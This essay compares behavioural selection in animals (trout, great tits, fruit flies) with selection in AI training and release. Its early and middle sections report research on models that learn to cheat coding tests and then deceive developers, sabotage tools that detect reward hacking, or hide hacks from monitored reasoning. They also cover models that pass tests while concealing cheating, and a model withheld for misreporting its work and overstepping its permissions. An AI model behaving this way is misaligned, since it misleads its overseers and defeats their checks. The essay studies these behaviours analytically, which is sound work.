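Betley and colleagues trained the model to imitate bad answers, which developers would normally avoid doing. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning could have the same effect. They chose coding environments from the training of Claude models that they knew were open to cheating. To make sure the model would find the cheats, the researchers described them beforehand, either in synthetic documents added to its training text or in its instructions. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before any tests had run.

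As the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of unrelated misbehavior also rose, even though no part of the training had rewarded deception or sabotage. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about deceiving its developers in about half of its responses. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own project, it tried 12 percent of the time to sabotage tools for detecting reward hacking.

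The researchers then added a line to the model's training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. A model that cheats with permission is following its instructions, so the cheating is no longer evidence of a bad character.

### Why the spread is unreliable

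Other researchers have had mixed results with models whose weights are public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but the wider effects were inconsistent. In 65 percent of trials of one test, a small model fabricated evidence of wrongdoing by a human colleague to expand its own role, yet it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of questions like those of Betley and colleagues. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

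Jose and Stastny (2026) got a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which models could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting kept their misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to cheat hardly changed models' other dispositions. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of coding tasks without describing any cheats. The models found many by themselves, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. The cheating carried over to some new environments, but the models' results on tests of sabotage, deception and character hardly changed. This was true even when the models were told during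 training that cheating was terrible, which should have made cheating stronger evidence of a bad character.

Yudelson and Ivanov showed that both models become broadly misaligned when they imitate insecure code, so the models are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that varied tasks taught a collection of separate tricks, while a few cheats that always work may encourage a model to see itself as a cheater. Alternatively, describing the cheats beforehand may connect them to other ideas about misbehavior. Anthropic's team and Golechha and colleagues both described the cheats in advance, though their models and environments differed in other ways too. Publication bias may also exaggerate the effect. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post recalls several private attempts that failed and were never published.

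### Teaching a model to avoid risk

These experiments trained bad behavior, but in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instill risk aversion, which they considered useful. An AI with bad aims might gamble on seizing resources if it cared only about the average payoff, but a sufficiently risk-averse one would prefer a modest, certain payment for cooperating.

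They specified how averse the model should be with a formula for the value of gaining x dollars:

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

Under this formula, each extra dollar is worth less than the last. A 50 percent chance of $100 is worth about as much as a certain $38, so the model should take a sure $40 over the gamble. But it should take a 75 percent chance of $600 over a sure $5.

The researchers wrote the formula into short first-person character descriptions, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A frozen copy of the model with the description in its instructions served as the teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions without the description, and training moved its word probabilities toward the teacher's. None of the questions looked like the final test, which offers a menu of gambles with exact odds.

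The best of twelve descriptions raised the share of choices that fit the formula from 14 to 91 percent in Gemma 4 31B and from 10 to 86 percent in Gemma 4 12B. The two Qwen models improved much less, from 19 to 39 percent and from 44 to 54 percent. In the larger Gemma model, the disposition carried over to gambles with computing time but hardly to gambles with human lives or a user's money. This may be partly intended, because the description calls for caution only with the model's own resources. The same model also became too cautious, refusing every time in a test where the formula favored taking the gamble.

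Dhoot and colleagues also checked for side effects. The largest consistent one was a stronger preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later. The third column below shows their results averaged over the twelve descriptions. For comparison, they trained each model on three other characters: one that sought risk, one that was neutral about it, and one that looked after a small-town mineral collection.

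| Model | Short-sighted choices before training | After risk-averse training | After mineral-collection training | After risk-seeking training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55 percent | 68 percent | 63 percent | 57 percent |
| Gemma 4 12B | 25 percent | 43 percent | 28 percent | 4 percent |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 33 percent | 72 percent | 53 percent | 25 percent |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 percent | 26 percent | 6 percent | 3 percent |

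In the Qwen models, about half of the increase in short-sightedness also appeared with the mineral collector, a character that had nothing to do with risk, so that half probably came from the training method. In the Gemma models, nearly all of the increase was specific to risk aversion. The risk-seeking character is like a second selection line bred in the opposite direction, and it made three of the four models less short-sighted. But the risk-neutral character, which the table leaves out, had a similar effect on those three, so the pattern is not simply that opposite characters have opposite effects.

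Caution and short-sightedness may go together because later rewards are usually less certain, and because people who write about playing safe often recommend taking what is on offer. A simpler explanation is that the description included an instruction to be content with modest, reliable pay. If so, the training would have taught part of the side effect directly. The model also learned by imitating a teacher, and rewarding an agent for cautious actions might not produce the same combination.

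### What each kind of link predicts

Genetic links and learned associations can both change a trait that was not rewarded, but a genetic link does not depend on what an action means. Aggressiveness would rise in the breeder's flock whether the breeder wanted bold birds for a laboratory or a circus. If models link traits through associations learned from text, the reason for an action should matter, and rewarding the same action should change other traits in one setting but not in another. The results from the computer security class and inoculation prompting both fit this prediction.

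Associations should also be easy to create by adding text, whereas creating a comparable link in animals takes something like the trout. Jose and Stastny tested this with about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it also began to reason that way about ethical questions. Learning to cheat without the documents had not caused this change.

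Breaking an old association was harder. Jose and Stastny wrote another 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model came to defend this view, even in debate, but when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behavior therefore does not reliably predict what else will change when training rewards that behavior.

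Lande's equation suggests that a developer who wants to keep one disposition and remove another should penalize the unwanted one directly. Anthropic's team tried something similar when it gave the misaligned model standard safety training, mostly on ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A biologist would treat behavior in the two settings as separate, imperfectly correlated traits, and would not expect selection on one to correct the other. A penalty for aggressive actions is more likely to work if developers apply it in the same kind of task that rewards boldness.

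## Selection that breeders, fishers and developers do not intend

Dmitri Belyaev deliberately bred his foxes to be tamer, but a fishing crew can change how bold the fish in a lake are without intending to. Fishing gear exploits the natural behavior of fish, and *Evolutionary effects of fishing gear on foraging behavior and life‐history traits* reports growing concern among biologists that gear may therefore drive the evolution of behavior. A gillnet, for example, hangs in the water like a curtain and catches fish that swim into it, so a fish that roams is at greater risk than one that stays under cover.

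### Gillnets and bold trout

Peter Biro and John Post measured the effect in *Rapid depletion of genotypes with fast growth and bold personality traits from harvested fish populations* (2008). According to the NZ Herald, they stocked two lakes in western Canada with two types of rainbow trout. One type sought food aggressively and grew quickly, while the other took fewer risks and grew slowly. They set gillnets for five days and moved them each day. The nets caught 50 percent of the fast growers and 30 percent of the slow ones, and the largest catch came on the first day.

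Practical Fishkeeping's *Fishing leads to shy fish* reports that the difference in catch between fast and slow growers did not depend on body size. Biro and Post therefore concluded that a minimum size limit, the usual way to protect a fishery, would not stop fishers from depleting the fast-growing types. In Lab Online's *The meek shall inherit the seas*, Biro says that bold types disappeared at three times the rate of shy ones. Catches of 50 and 30 percent differ by less than a factor of two, so the threefold figure must measure something else, perhaps how quickly the nets caught each type.

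Suppose a lake starts with equal numbers of fast-growing and slow-growing fish. After the netting, 50 fast growers remain for every 70 slow ones, so the fast growers' share falls from 50 to 42 percent. If the survivors bred equally well and their young inherited their growth rate, five such rounds would reduce the share to 16 percent. But fish that grow fast tend to lay more eggs. If each surviving fast grower left 40 percent more offspring than a slow one, the shares would stay the same.

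Biro and Post attributed the result to the fast growers' boldness and activity. This is plausible, but the two types also differed in growth and appetite, and perhaps in other ways. Deakin University's *fished out!* describes a later experiment in which Biro netted all areas of each lake at random, with gear that did not select for size, and still caught fast growers at twice the rate of slow ones. He again attributed the difference to boldness.

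Work on carp comes closer to testing boldness itself. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of vulnerability to hook‐and‐line fishing* concludes that angling selected directly on the carp's boldness and only indirectly on their growth. It also cites a study of wild fish that found no selection on how they used feeding patches. But Alexander Wilson and colleagues reported in 2011 that anglers caught timid bluegill sunfish more often than bold ones. Fishing therefore does not always make fish shyer, because the effect depends on the gear and on where bold and timid fish spend their time.

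None of these experiments followed the fish for long enough to see evolution, but a captive experiment on zebrafish did. The researchers bred one line from small fish, much as a fishery with a minimum size limit leaves the small ones to breed, and another line from large fish. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* reports that the young of the small-selected line were significantly less bold in an open tank than those of the large-selected line, although the researchers had selected only for size. The comparison doesn't show which line's boldness changed, since breeding from large fish could have raised boldness in the large-selected line.

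### Hatcheries and captive colonies

Hatcheries can select for boldness, which gillnets select against. A person or machine feeds young hatchery trout from above the water, where no herons hunt, so a trout that hesitates misses meals without being any safer.

In 1991 Jörgen Johnsson and Mark Abrahams compared young wild steelhead, a sea-going form of rainbow trout, with crosses between steelhead and a domesticated strain. The crosses were more willing to feed where a predator could reach them. A cross inherits genes from the domesticated strain but not its parents' experience, so the difference is probably at least partly genetic. The experiment can't show whether the difference arose because farmers had deliberately bred for a related trait, such as fast growth, or from captivity alone.

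Captive breeding for conservation raises the same problem, even without deliberate selection for growth. M. Elsbeth McPhee (2004) tested oldfield mice from populations that had spent different numbers of generations in captivity. The longer a population had been captive, the less likely its mice were to take cover after seeing a predator. Responses also varied more among these mice, as expected if predators were no longer removing the animals that reacted badly. The study compared only a few populations, so chance differences between their founders could explain some of the pattern.

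The evidence on aggressiveness is less consistent. Daniel Ruzzante's 1994 review of domesticated fish found that it increased in some comparisons and decreased in others. The hawk-dove game suggests why. A fish that can guard the spot where pellets fall may gain by fighting, but if a hatchery scatters plenty of food across the tank, fighting only wastes time.

### Traps and biased samples

Biro and Niels Dingemanse warned in *Sampling bias resulting from animal personality* (2009) that researchers who trap animals to study their personalities may get an unrepresentative sample, because bold and active animals enter traps more readily. *Behavioural responses to human‐induced change*, a review of research on fishing, reports that active guppies came across an unbaited trap more often, but exploratory ones were more likely to enter it.

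Trapping can therefore change both which animals remain in a population and which animals people see. Suppose a pond holds 100 bold and 100 shy fish, and a trap catches 60 of the bold fish and 20 of the shy ones.

| | Bold fish | Shy fish | Share that are bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pond at the start | 100 | 100 | 50 percent |
| In the trap | 60 | 20 | **75 percent** |
| Left in the pond if nobody returns the catch | 40 | 80 | **33 percent** |
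| In the trap the second time | 24 | 16 | 60 percent |

Because the trap catches bold fish more readily than shy ones, its catch makes the pond's fish look bolder than they are. This happens even if the researcher returns the fish, which leaves the pond unchanged. If the researcher keeps them, the remaining fish are shyer on average. A second catch correctly shows this decline in boldness, but it still suggests that most of the fish are bold when two-thirds are shy.

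Researchers can't detect a trap's bias from its catch alone. They need a second method that catches different animals, or a population whose makeup they already know. Biro and Post had stocked the lakes themselves, so they could compare the catch with the fish they had put in.

### Companies test before they release

AI companies also detect some behaviors more easily than others. They train a model, test it, and then release it, retrain it or discard it. This stage is called developer iteration in the behavioral selection model, in which a computation gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. A computation that earns high reward in training has no influence on users if the company notices what it does and withholds the model.

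An AI that cares only about reward does well in training, but a developer can expose it with what some researchers call an honest test, a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward takes the offer, even if it expects the developers to retrain it in response. An AI that wants to be deployed turns the offer down, and so does an AI that behaves as its developers intended.

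Testing can therefore favor either a good disposition or the appearance of one. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models. Sixty are honest, 36 cheat openly, and 4 cheat only when they judge that nobody is checking. The company's test rejects 90 percent of the open cheaters, but only 5 percent of the honest models and the same share of the concealed cheaters. A second round uses new questions and rejects each group at the same rate as before.

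| | Honest | Open cheaters | Concealed cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 60.0 percent | 36.0 percent | 4.0 percent |
| After one round | 88.5 percent | 5.6 percent | 5.9 percent |
| After two rounds | 93.2 percent | 0.6 percent | 6.2 percent |

Testing clearly helps the company, because it reduces cheaters of both kinds from 40 to about 7 percent of the candidates. But nearly all the remaining cheaters are concealed ones. Honest models and concealed cheaters pass at the same rate, so the odds of an honest model against a concealed cheater are still 15 to 1, as they were before the test. As with two motivations that earn equal reward, something other than the test has to determine which one is selected.

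In practice, concealed cheaters might do worse than this. To behave differently in tests and in real use, an AI has to tell them apart, and it may misjudge. Researchers may also be able to detect concealment by examining a model's internal activity. However, an AI that badly wants to be deployed has more reason than an open cheater to avoid failing tests.

Companies also seldom choose among 100 models. More often they retrain the one that failed, and retraining can create a disposition rather than just filter for it. If developers repeatedly train on tasks that resemble their tests, the model may learn to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized its safety tests as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse on some of the tests.

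### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. The reasoning is useful for this only if the model has no incentive to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

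Suppose a pass earns one point, and an honest attempt at a task passes half the time while a shortcut passes 90 percent of the time. The grader subtracts 0.6 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt then earns 0.5 on average, a mentioned shortcut earns 0.3, and an unmentioned one earns 0.9. Training would make open cheating rarer, as the developer hoped, but silent cheating would become more common than either alternative. If the grader instead penalized shortcuts it detected in the finished work, both kinds would earn 0.3 and training would favor honest attempts.

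The results fit this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

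If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 at the end. Hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Hacks that it did mention fell from 89 to 80, or about 10 percent, while the terminology fell 61 percent, so the model was probably also discussing the hacks it still mentioned in fewer or different words. Anyone counting only those words would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was increasing.

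In a similar run that Google did after it stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking in the affected run. But the comparison covers only two runs, and one key-and-chest experiment described earlier showed how much runs with identical settings can differ. The affected run was also small and not part of any production model, so it doesn't establish that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts.

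The figures also do not show that the model meant to deceive anyone. An update that lowers the probability of certain words makes them rarer whether or not the model has any notion of a reader. Likewise, a fish can stay out of a trap without knowing what the trap is for. But an unintended omission is as much of a problem as a deliberate one for a developer who relies on the model's reasoning.

Anthropic has made mistakes similar to Google's, as the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). Redwood points out that a model trained this way may game its training without anyone noticing, or may misbehave deliberately while its reasoning makes the misbehavior look like an accident. If a company then uses the model's reasoning as starting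 material for a later model, the later model could learn the same habit. Redwood also notes that Anthropic does not currently rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report, which limits the immediate damage.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had become worse in other ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't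 quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Here the company selected at the point of release, for dispositions rather than capability and at some commercial cost. A developer's tests can thus block a model that training had made more capable. We would expect this combination of traits if training had rewarded finished tasks and seldom penalized overstepping, but other causes fit equally well, and researchers can't tell from a single model which is right. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method intended to answer this kind of question by measuring how much each of several training pressures contributes to making a trait more common. Researchers would have to apply it during training, not to the finished model.

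The decision alone did not change any model's weights. If OpenAI kept the training tasks that had produced the overstepping, the next model would probably learn the same habit, and OpenAI would have to catch it again.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI trained the model against close copies of the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed, its better results could partly reflect skill at those tests. A pass would be much stronger evidence of a change in disposition if OpenAI instead changed the underlying tasks and then used tests that had played no part in training.

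### Studying only the models that pass

Outside researchers mostly study models that companies chose to release, so release decisions also affect what they can learn. For instance, planfulness could have risen across model generations because training rewards planning, or because companies released the versions that plan and shelved the ones that don't. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by studying only the finished public models.

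Selective release can even create a correlation between traits that are unrelated among the models companies train. Suppose companies train 50 capable models and 50 weak ones, and half of each group is cautious and half reckless. They release every model except the 25 that are both weak and reckless. All of the released weak models are then cautious, compared with half of the capable ones. An outside researcher would find a correlation of −0.5 between capability and caution, and might conclude that capability comes at the expense of caution.

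The remedy resembles what Biro and Post did when they stocked their lakes. A company knows every version it trained, including those it abandoned, and could publish results from the same tests for all of them.

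## When varied environments keep several behavioral types alive

Gillnets, hatcheries and release tests all favor some behavioral types over others, yet most wild populations still contain both bold and shy animals. A common explanation is that conditions vary, so each type does well in some places or years. Whether this variation keeps both types, only the bold or only the shy depends on how the animals compete.

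### Good years and bad years

Suppose good and bad years alternate. Bold animals leave 1.5 offspring each in a good year and 0.6 in a bad one, while shy animals always leave 1. The bold type has the higher average, 1.05, but its numbers shrink over time. A group of 100 bold animals grows to 150 in a good year and falls to 90 in the bad year that follows. After 20 years only 35 remain, while the number of shy animals is unchanged.

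Growth multiplies from one year to the next, so the winner is the type with the highest *geometric mean* fitness. For n years, this is the nth root of the yearly fitnesses multiplied together. For the bold type it is √(1.5 × 0.6) = 0.95, and for the shy type it is 1. A useful approximation shows how much a type loses by fluctuating:

geometric mean ≈ arithmetic mean − variance / (2 × arithmetic mean)

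If bold animals left 1.7 offspring in good years, their numbers would grow by 2% every two years and they would replace the shy ones. Alternating years slow the losing type's decline and make it less steady, but they do not stop it.

Takacs and Bourrat, in *The arithmetic mean of what*, caution that the geometric mean is not always the right measure of fitness. It works here because a bad year affects every bold animal at once. If half of them met good conditions and half met bad ones every year, the bold type would grow by 5 percent a year and outcompete the others.

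Variation between years can also favor parents that produce both bold and shy offspring. If a quarter of a parent's young are bold, its line multiplies by 1.125 in good years and 0.9 in bad ones, so it grows by about 1 percent every two years. That is better than either an all-bold or an all-shy line does. Biologists call this bet-hedging. It keeps both behaviors in the population through a single type of parent that produces both kinds of young.

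### Habitats side by side

Now suppose the good and bad conditions are two neighboring habitats, and half of the young settle in each. If the survivors from both habitats compete in one pool for all the breeding places, the shy type disappears because the bold type has the higher average, 1.05.

The result changes if each habitat supplies a fixed share of the next generation, for example because each has room for a fixed number of breeders. Karlin (1976) describes this model, known as soft selection, as the opposite of the single-pool model, known as hard selection.

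Let cᵢ be the share of breeders that habitat i supplies, and wᵢ the bold type's fitness there divided by the shy type's. A few bold animals in a shy population compete almost entirely with shy ones, so their numbers multiply by Σ cᵢwᵢ each generation. A few shy animals in a bold population multiply by Σ cᵢ/wᵢ. Each type can therefore invade when rare if

Σ cᵢwᵢ > 1 and Σ cᵢ/wᵢ > 1

The table applies this to the same fitnesses as before, 1.5 and 0.6 against 1.

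| Share of breeders from the habitat that suits bold animals | Growth of bold type when rare | Growth of shy type when rare | Eventual share of bold animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.96 | 1.27 | 0 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.05 | 1.17 | **25 percent** |
| 60 percent | 1.14 | 1.07 | **70 percent** |
| 70 percent | 1.23 | 0.97 | 100 percent |

Both types last because the number of places in each habitat is limited. While bold animals are rare, they take nearly all their places in the good habitat from shy animals. Once they are common, they mostly take places from each other.

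When selection is weak, both types persist only within a narrow range of habitat proportions. With fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.6, both persist if the habitat that suits bold animals supplies between 44 and 67 percent of the breeders. With fitnesses of 1.05 and 0.96, the range shrinks to between 44.4 and 46.7 percent.

A compromise type might also replace both. De Meeûs and Goudet (2000) argued that a single type always takes over in the long run. Kisdi (2001) disputed this, citing earlier work with Geritz which found that, under soft selection, a population evolves more than one type in a wide range of conditions.

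In the example with equal habitats, moderately bold animals with fitnesses of 1.3 and 0.9 would replace both extremes, while those with fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.7 could not establish themselves. The dividing line is halfway between the extremes' fitnesses, at 1.25 and 0.8. Two types are therefore more likely to last where intermediate behavior works badly.

### Rovers and sitters

Even in a uniform environment, a behavioral type can gain from being rare, as hawks do in the hawk-dove game. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence. In *Maintaining a behaviour polymorphism by frequency-dependent selection on a single gene*, Fitzpatrick, Feder and colleagues (2007) tested for it in fruit fly larvae. Larvae with one version of the *foraging* gene, called rovers, move more while feeding and are more likely to explore new food patches. Larvae with the other version, called sitters, tend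 to stay where they are.

The researchers put 32 newly hatched larvae in each vial, with rovers and sitters in ratios of 3 to 1, 1 to 1 or 1 to 3. They cut the sugar and yeast in the food by either 75 or 85 percent, and counted how many of each type survived to become pupae. On the poorer food, each type survived best when it was in the minority. On the slightly richer food, the ratio made no detectable difference.

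Rovers and sitters from natural strains may differ in other genes too, so the researchers repeated the experiment on the poorer food with sitters that differed from rovers only by a mutation in the *foraging* gene. Each type again did best when rare, which is strong evidence that the gene itself is responsible.

The experiment measured survival only within single generations, so it shows that rarity is an advantage but not that this advantage maintains both types over time, as it should. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also don't know exactly how the larvae compete. Still, the researchers kept conditions within each experiment as uniform as they could, so a shortage of food protected the rarer type, rather than variety in the environment.

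### One flexible type instead of two fixed ones

Varied environments can also favor plasticity, in which each animal adjusts its own behavior. Suppose a flexible type acts boldly in good conditions and shyly in bad ones, but leaves 10 percent fewer offspring because it spends time working out which conditions it is in. It leaves 1.35 offspring in good conditions and 0.9 in bad ones. When good and bad years alternate, it multiplies by 1.22 every two years, while the shy type stays level and the bold type shrinks. It would also replace both fixed types in the two equal habitats, with either kind of competition.

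The flexible type depends on accurate information about conditions. If each flexible animal misjudges them one time in four, the type's advantage over the shy type in alternating years almost vanishes. If each misjudges them one time in three, the shy type does better.

A population of flexible animals can look like a mixture of fixed types. An observer would find bold animals in one wood and shy ones in the next, even if any of them would change its behavior after moving. Researchers have to test the same individuals under different conditions to tell flexible animals from fixed types.

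### Great tits from year to year

Dingemanse (2003), in *Natural selection and avian personality in a fluctuating environment*, followed wild great tits in the Netherlands over three years. The birds' winter food depends heavily on beech trees, which produce large seed crops in some years and almost none in others. The study covered one winter with a good crop and two without. The work on survival appeared as a journal article in 2004.

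| Winter | Females that survived better | Males that survived better |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000, few beech seeds | Fast explorers | Slow explorers |
| 2000–2001, many beech seeds | Slow explorers | Fast explorers |
| 2001–2002, few beech seeds | Fast explorers | Slow explorers |

Dingemanse suggests that males dominate females at food, so females suffer most when food is short, but an aggressive, fast-exploring female can still compete for it. After a rich winter, more birds survive to compete for territories in spring, and this contest matters most to males. The explanation fits the results, but Dingemanse proposed it after seeing them, and they include only one rich winter.

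The number of a mother's young that joined the breeding population also depended on her exploration score. In the rich year, mothers at both extremes had the most young join, while in the poor years intermediate mothers tended to do best. Among the 44 rich-year pairs with scores for both parents, pairs of two fast or two slow explorers produced more surviving young than mixed pairs.

Selection can slow the loss of a type when it favors that type in one sex and works against it in the other. If a gene for fast exploration raised females' survival from 50 to 60 percent and lowered males' from 50 to 40 percent, its carriers' average survival would not change. Reversals in selection from year to year also slow the loss, but in the simple model above they cannot prevent it. Real great tits live for several years and inherit genes from two parents, and both facts can change that result.

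Year-to-year changes in conditions might also favor intermediate behavior. Intermediate explorers did not survive best in any combination of sex and year, but their survival varied least, which may have given them the longest life expectancy. Dingemanse suggests that they may be more flexible than birds at the extremes. If so, the fluctuations would favor moderate, flexible birds over a mixture of fast and slow ones.

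A 2016 study by Marion Nicolaus and colleagues looked at crowding. According to the Max Planck Society's *Competition favours shy tits*, they monitored 600 nest boxes in 12 woods for four years. As density rose, fast explorers survived less well and slow explorers survived better, by about the same amount. Most of the variation in selection came from changes in density between years, not from differences between woods.

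This agrees with Dingemanse's results for females but not for males. Spring competition was probably strongest after the winter with many beech seeds, yet fast-exploring males survived better that year. The two studies covered different years and places, and three or four years may be too few to tell which pattern is typical.

Nicolaus and colleagues also tested whether the birds adjusted their exploration to crowding. The best response to a more crowded year would have been to explore more slowly, but the birds explored faster. The researchers think this is why selection favors a mix of types over a single flexible one. Adjusting in the wrong direction does keep a flexible type from outcompeting the mix, but it doesn't by itself protect whichever type is losing.

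Plasticity can also differ between types. Abbey-Lee and Dingemanse (2019), in *Adaptive individual variation in phenological responses to perceived predation levels*, manipulated how much danger from predators great tits perceived. Fast explorers bred relatively late when the danger seemed low and relatively early when it seemed high. A bird can thus have a lasting disposition to explore and still adjust other behavior, such as when it breeds.

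### Falcons and kittiwakes

Gulotta and Mathot (2022) looked for similar reversals in peregrine falcons in Arctic Canada (*Does fluctuating selection maintain variation in nest defense behavior*). They visited nests and recorded how close each parent came to the observer within two minutes, treating a closer approach as stronger defense. Individual falcons differed consistently, with a repeatability of 0.37 within a year and 0.30 between years.

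Female falcons that defended their nests more strongly tended to raise more young in 2018 and fewer in 2019. The selection gradients were 0.25 (95 percent interval −0.24 to 0.82) and −0.30 (−0.70 to 0.21). Both intervals included zero, as did the interval for the difference between the years. Even if nest defense had no effect on breeding success, two independent estimates would have opposite signs half the time. Among males, both estimates were positive. These results therefore only weakly support the idea that fluctuating selection keeps different behavioral types in the population.

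Harsh conditions also don't have to favor one type over another. Mckendrick, Patrick and colleagues' *Environmentally induced stress affects fitness of bold and shy alike* (2026) found that environmental stress affected the fitness of both bold and shy kittiwakes, which are seabirds. If bad years reduce every type's fitness in the same proportion, they don't change the mix of types.

### Selection in five populations

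A study of one population can't show whether selection differs more between years or between places. In *Heterogeneous selection on exploration behavior within and among West European populations*, Mouchet, Cole and colleagues (2021) combined data on more than 3,500 great tits from five populations in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The populations had 35 nest-box plots in total, and researchers had followed each population for 4 to 18 years.

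The researchers estimated a bird's fitness in a given year by giving it one point if it survived to breed again and half a point for each of its young that joined the local breeding population. On average, exploration had no effect on this score. But the effect varied more than chance would produce, and it was positive in some places and years and negative in others.

| Where selection on exploration differed | Share of the variation in selection |
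|---|---|
| Between populations | 47 percent |
| Between plots in the same population | 13 percent |
| Between years, across all populations | 19 percent |
| Between years, differently in each population | 11 percent |
| Between years, differently in each plot | 9 percent |

Differences between places therefore accounted for more of the variation than changes over time did. The 47 percent figure is rough because it comes from only five populations, but the evidence that selection differed between them is good.

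Variation between places is also the kind that can protect both types, provided that each place supplies a fairly fixed share of the breeders. This condition may roughly hold for great tits, because they defend territories and a wood has room for only a limited number of pairs. Mouchet and colleagues did not test whether it does.

The populations differed little in exploration, with place and year together explaining only 4 percent of the variation among first-year birds. If selection favors different birds in different places, the populations should diverge, but the researchers suggest that birds moving between places and selection changing from year to year may keep them alike. Every wood would then have a mixture of types, though not necessarily the mixture best suited to it.

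The cause of the differences in selection is still unknown. Adding breeding density to the analysis did not explain them, which limits how widely the results of Nicolaus and colleagues apply. Extra food did not drive the variation in selection on activity either, according to a later chapter of Mouchet's doctoral thesis. The researchers could not test whether rare types had an advantage, because many plots held too few birds to measure how common each type was.

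### City birds and forest birds

A city packs parks, roads and buildings into a small area, so it might hold a wider range of behavioral types than a forest. *Behavioral DiverCity* (Gervais, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested this over nine years with more than 1,000 great tits from eight sites in Montpellier, in southern France, and an oak forest 20 kilometers away.

They measured aggression, response to stress and exploration. A researcher held each bird, moved a finger toward its beak and scored its aggression from 0 to 3. The researcher also timed the bird's breathing while holding it to measure its response to stress. To measure exploration, they counted the bird's flights and hops during four minutes in an unfamiliar cage. They then compared how much individuals differed from each other in each habitat, relative to that habitat's average.

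City birds differed from each other 1.5 times as much as forest birds did in aggression and 1.35 times as much in breathing rate. In exploration, forest birds differed from each other 3.67 times as much as city birds did. A single environment can therefore be associated with more variety in one disposition and less in another.

The variety of the habitat doesn't explain these differences well. Variation between birds showed no clear trend with the share of ground covered by buildings and roads, or with how much that share varied within a site. The comparison used only a handful of sites, so it could have missed a modest trend. The study also included only one forest, so some of the contrast may be peculiar to it. Fewer than a quarter of the birds took the exploration test more than once, which makes it harder to separate lasting differences from temporary ones.

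Earlier work found that selection acted against extreme explorers in both habitats, so selection does not obviously explain why city birds explore so uniformly either. Gervais and colleagues suggest that city birds may all get used to new things in much the same way, in which case plasticity would have made them more alike. Stronger competition in the forest, where birds occupied more of the nest boxes, could also have increased the variety there.

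Skinks that have invaded new islands also vary less in behavior. *Biological invasions as a selective filter driving behavioral divergence* reports that invasive populations in Hawaii, New Zealand and Lord Howe Island were all more exploratory than skinks from the native range, and that individuals differed much less in exploration. Chance could reduce variation in a small group of founders, but it would be unlikely to raise average exploration in all three places. Moving to a new place seems to have filtered out the less exploratory skinks.

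### Differences among clones

Individuals can behave differently even when they have the same genes and nearly the same surroundings. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose daughters are clones. In 2017 David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf reported that mollies separated at birth and raised in nearly identical tanks still developed consistent differences in behavior. Giving young fish more time with companions before separating them did not change how much they differed.

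In a second experiment, published in 2022, Laskowski and colleagues used cameras to track cloned mollies through their first ten weeks. The fish already behaved differently on the first day, and those differences predicted how they behaved ten weeks later. The differences also grew with age. Slight differences between eggs or tanks, or chance events in brain development, may have started them.

A mixture of bold and shy animals therefore does not prove that selection maintains both. Unless mothers pass on boldness in some way other than genes, selection could also do little to remove variation like that of the mollies, because a bold molly's daughters have the same genes as a shy one's.

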